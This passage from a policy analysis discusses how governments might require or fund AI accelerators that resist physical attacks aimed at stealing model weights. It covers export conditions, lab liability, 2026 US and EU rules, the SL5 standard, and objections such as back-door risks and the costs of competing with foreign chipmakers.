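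Jang (2025), in *American AI Exports Program Comments*, applied similar reasoning to model weights. A 2025 executive order created a program to promote exports of American AI systems and required proposals to include security measures. Jang, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, advised the Commerce Department to consider whether the accelerators in each package support confidential computing. She also pointed out that no US government publication or international standard covered the technology at the accelerator level. China's 2025 standard for confidential computing didn't either.

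As written, this recommendation would do little for security against nation-states. Nvidia's current data-center chips already support confidential computing, so the condition would mostly reward Nvidia for what it sells today and put some pressure on rivals without the feature. Jang says the technology can protect weights even from state actors with physical access, but Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attack. She also suggests considering outside audits and attacks by independent testers, which is the start of a stricter test than checking whether the feature exists. A condition that chips survive a specified physical attack would give vendors a reason to improve them.

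Security conditions on chip exports work only if the government is willing to refuse sales that don't meet them. If it wants American chips in a country badly enough to approve such sales anyway, vendors will learn that the conditions are optional. A buyer with another supplier can also ignore the conditions.

### Security duties on labs

A government could instead regulate the labs and leave them to demand security from vendors. It could require labs to protect against a stated class of attacker, or make them pay for part of the damage after a theft. If the lab in the earlier example had to pay a tenth of the outsiders' $100 billion loss, its own loss would double to $20 billion. A feature that halves the risk would then be worth $500 million a year to the lab instead of $250 million.

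Liability costs taxpayers little, since labs and their customers pay. But victims may never learn that a state has stolen a model, or be able to prove that the theft caused their losses. A lab that can't pay $10 billion in damages also has less reason to fear owing it. A fixed security requirement avoids these problems because it applies before any theft, as long as inspectors can check compliance.

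Labs might meet either kind of duty with guards and locked rooms, which would create no new demand for secure chips. The duty would affect chips mainly when labs wanted to place valuable models in buildings that other people control.

### US and EU rules in December 2026

No public US or EU rule appears to require an accelerator to resist physical attack. The rules and drafts that come closest deal mainly with companies, data centers or exports.

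*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord with six AI companies is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. One of the six is Nvidia, a chip vendor. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The standards could still include protection for model weights, but the published commitments cover how companies manage risk and set no test for chips. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, when the White House announced the accord, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

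The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put oversight of the most advanced AI in a civilian-led federal framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The bill would mainly determine who supervises the labs. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, applies directly to hardware. It would require exported chips to verify their location but would not require them to protect the model weights they hold.

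The defense law also requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by states, according to the legislative news site Legis1. That guidance could influence vendors even if it were voluntary. For data centers more generally, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) found that no federal agency is responsible for analyzing new risks and leading the response to an attack.

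Standards for AI data centers are at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes confidential computing and hardware roots of trust as useful but sets no requirements for either. It also says that established standards for AI data centers are lacking. In July, NIST held a workshop with talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's own AI standards center (NIST, 2026), so federal officials at least know of the stricter proposals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adapting a proven general standard until a specific one exists. The SL5 draft does this by adding to NIST's main catalog of security controls.

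The SL5 draft is the only one of these documents that lists detailed requirements for accelerators, but it is voluntary. The Task Force's members include chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group plans to build prototypes and propose joint research with agencies such as DARPA, so its work could become the technical basis for a grant or a purchase.

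The EU comes somewhat closer to a requirement for chips. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code includes confidential computing among its measures for protecting unreleased weights, but a lab can meet that with existing products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products, including many kinds of hardware. It places tamper-resistant microprocessors in a class that needs outside assessment but does not require other processors to resist tampering. If the EU applied that class to accelerators, a vendor could face more checks for adding tamper resistance.

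The European standards body ETSI has also published a specification for AI computing platforms. It supports secure startup and bans remote access to the most powerful accounts, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. Both measures are similar to items on the commercial list.

### Objections to mandates

Rules that require a specific design go out of date quickly. The second version of the US standard for cryptographic modules came out in 2001 and the third came out 18 years later, while Nvidia releases new chips every year. A rule that required today's best memory encryption could force vendors to keep an old design after a better one appeared. Regulators can avoid much of this problem by specifying the attack a chip must withstand and leaving the method to the vendor. They would still have to update the attack, but a test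 such as "two specialists with $100,000 of equipment and a week of access" should last longer than a list of required circuits. However, it is harder to judge whether a chip passes such a test, and vendors would dispute failures.

A rule can also lead companies to pursue the certificate instead of the security, as the makers of British card terminals did. Part of the remedy is to stop vendors from choosing and paying their own testers. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and the credentials of real insiders. A vendor can't prepare for such a test with paperwork. Nevo would also require serious flaws to be fixed quickly, although most flaws in silicon would have to wait for the next chip.

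The back-door objection has a precedent in the Clipper chip, which CNAS also cites as a warning. In 1993 the US government promoted it for encrypting phone calls and planned to hold copies of its keys so that officials with legal authority could listen in. The next year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could evade the government's access by forging a 16-bit check value, which took at most 65,536 tries. Few private buyers wanted the chip, and the plan collapsed.

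Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, drew on that history in an August 2025 blog post. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors, because a hidden hardware control gives hackers and hostile states a single point to attack. The argument is persuasive against remote shutdown. If one stolen key could disable a million accelerators, the control would be more dangerous than many of the thefts it was supposed to prevent.

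Most protections on the state-grade list, such as memory integrity protection and tamper sensors, don't let a government read data or switch a chip off remotely. An attacker who learned to trigger the sensors falsely could interrupt service, but the lab could reload the weights if the chip erased only its own copy. The most dangerous existing control is the vendor's key for signing firmware, because a government could order the vendor to sign altered code. Chips already depend on that key, and a mandate could reduce the danger by requiring a second signature from the customer.

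Nvidia has since accepted more outside checking. Reber's 2025 post allowed for monitoring software that customers choose to use. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. The tool, which already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. The requirement doesn't contradict the 2025 post, because the tool is neither a kill switch nor a way to read a customer's data. But some customers must now use the tool to satisfy the US government, so it is no longer only a service for them.

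In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Tamper resistance can make foreign buyers' distrust worse, because a chip that stops thieves from looking inside also makes it harder for its owner to check for a back door. One response is to publish the design. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chips that could verify international agreements on AI, with added mechanisms that are fully open source but protected from tampering by states.

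An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so buyers would also need to take some chips apart. If someone had altered 1 percent of a large shipment, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. At $40,000 per chip, the sample would cost $12 million. A careful state might alter only a few chips for one target, and sampling would probably miss those.

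The last objection is that requiring the protection may favor foreign rivals. If American chips became 2 percent slower and more expensive while foreign ones did not, some customers would switch. Rules can also favor large companies over small ones. The $500 million design that adds $100 per chip for a vendor selling 5 million would add $5,000 for a new company selling 100,000. Public funding for a shared, open design would reduce this second problem. To limit the loss of customers to foreign vendors, a government could require the protection only for models above a set level of danger and let everyone else switch it off. A 2 percent gap also matters less than the difference between chip generations, though it would matter more in a close race.

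### Paying now and deciding later

Nevo and the Task Force both favor a middle position in which the government or the industry would pay now to develop and test the means of reaching SL5, while a decision on whether to require their use could wait. Nevo argues that this does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to deploy the tools until the need is clear. This approach also avoids mandating technology that doesn't exist yet.

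Early work on SL5 can be worth paying for even if a government doesn't think SL5 is likely to become necessary. Suppose this preparation costs $1 billion, and without it a secure chip would arrive three years too late if the need arose. In the earlier example, the protection is worth $2.5 billion a year to outsiders, so the delay would cost them $7.5 billion. Preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of needing the chip is above about 13 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration.

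It is difficult to keep the option open with hardware. A new accelerator takes far longer to develop than the six months in the Task Force's target, so having a tested design isn't enough. Either the protective circuits must already be in the chips that AI labs own, switched off, or someone must keep a smaller secure fleet ready for the most important models. Unused circuits still take up chip area in every generation. Basic memory encryption would take up around 0.2 percent, by the earlier rough estimate, and a government could plausibly pay vendors to include it. A reserve of 10,000 accelerators would cost $400 million at $40,000 each, and its owner would have to replace it every few years.

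The later decision may also never come. By the time a model is dangerous enough to need SL5, its lab will have strong reasons to keep working at full speed, and the government may want it to. The Institute for Security and Technology considers it likely that, on the current path, AI will be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. A government could reduce this risk by announcing in advance which capability would trigger a requirement. Vendors would then have some reason to prepare early, because they would expect labs to need compliant chips.
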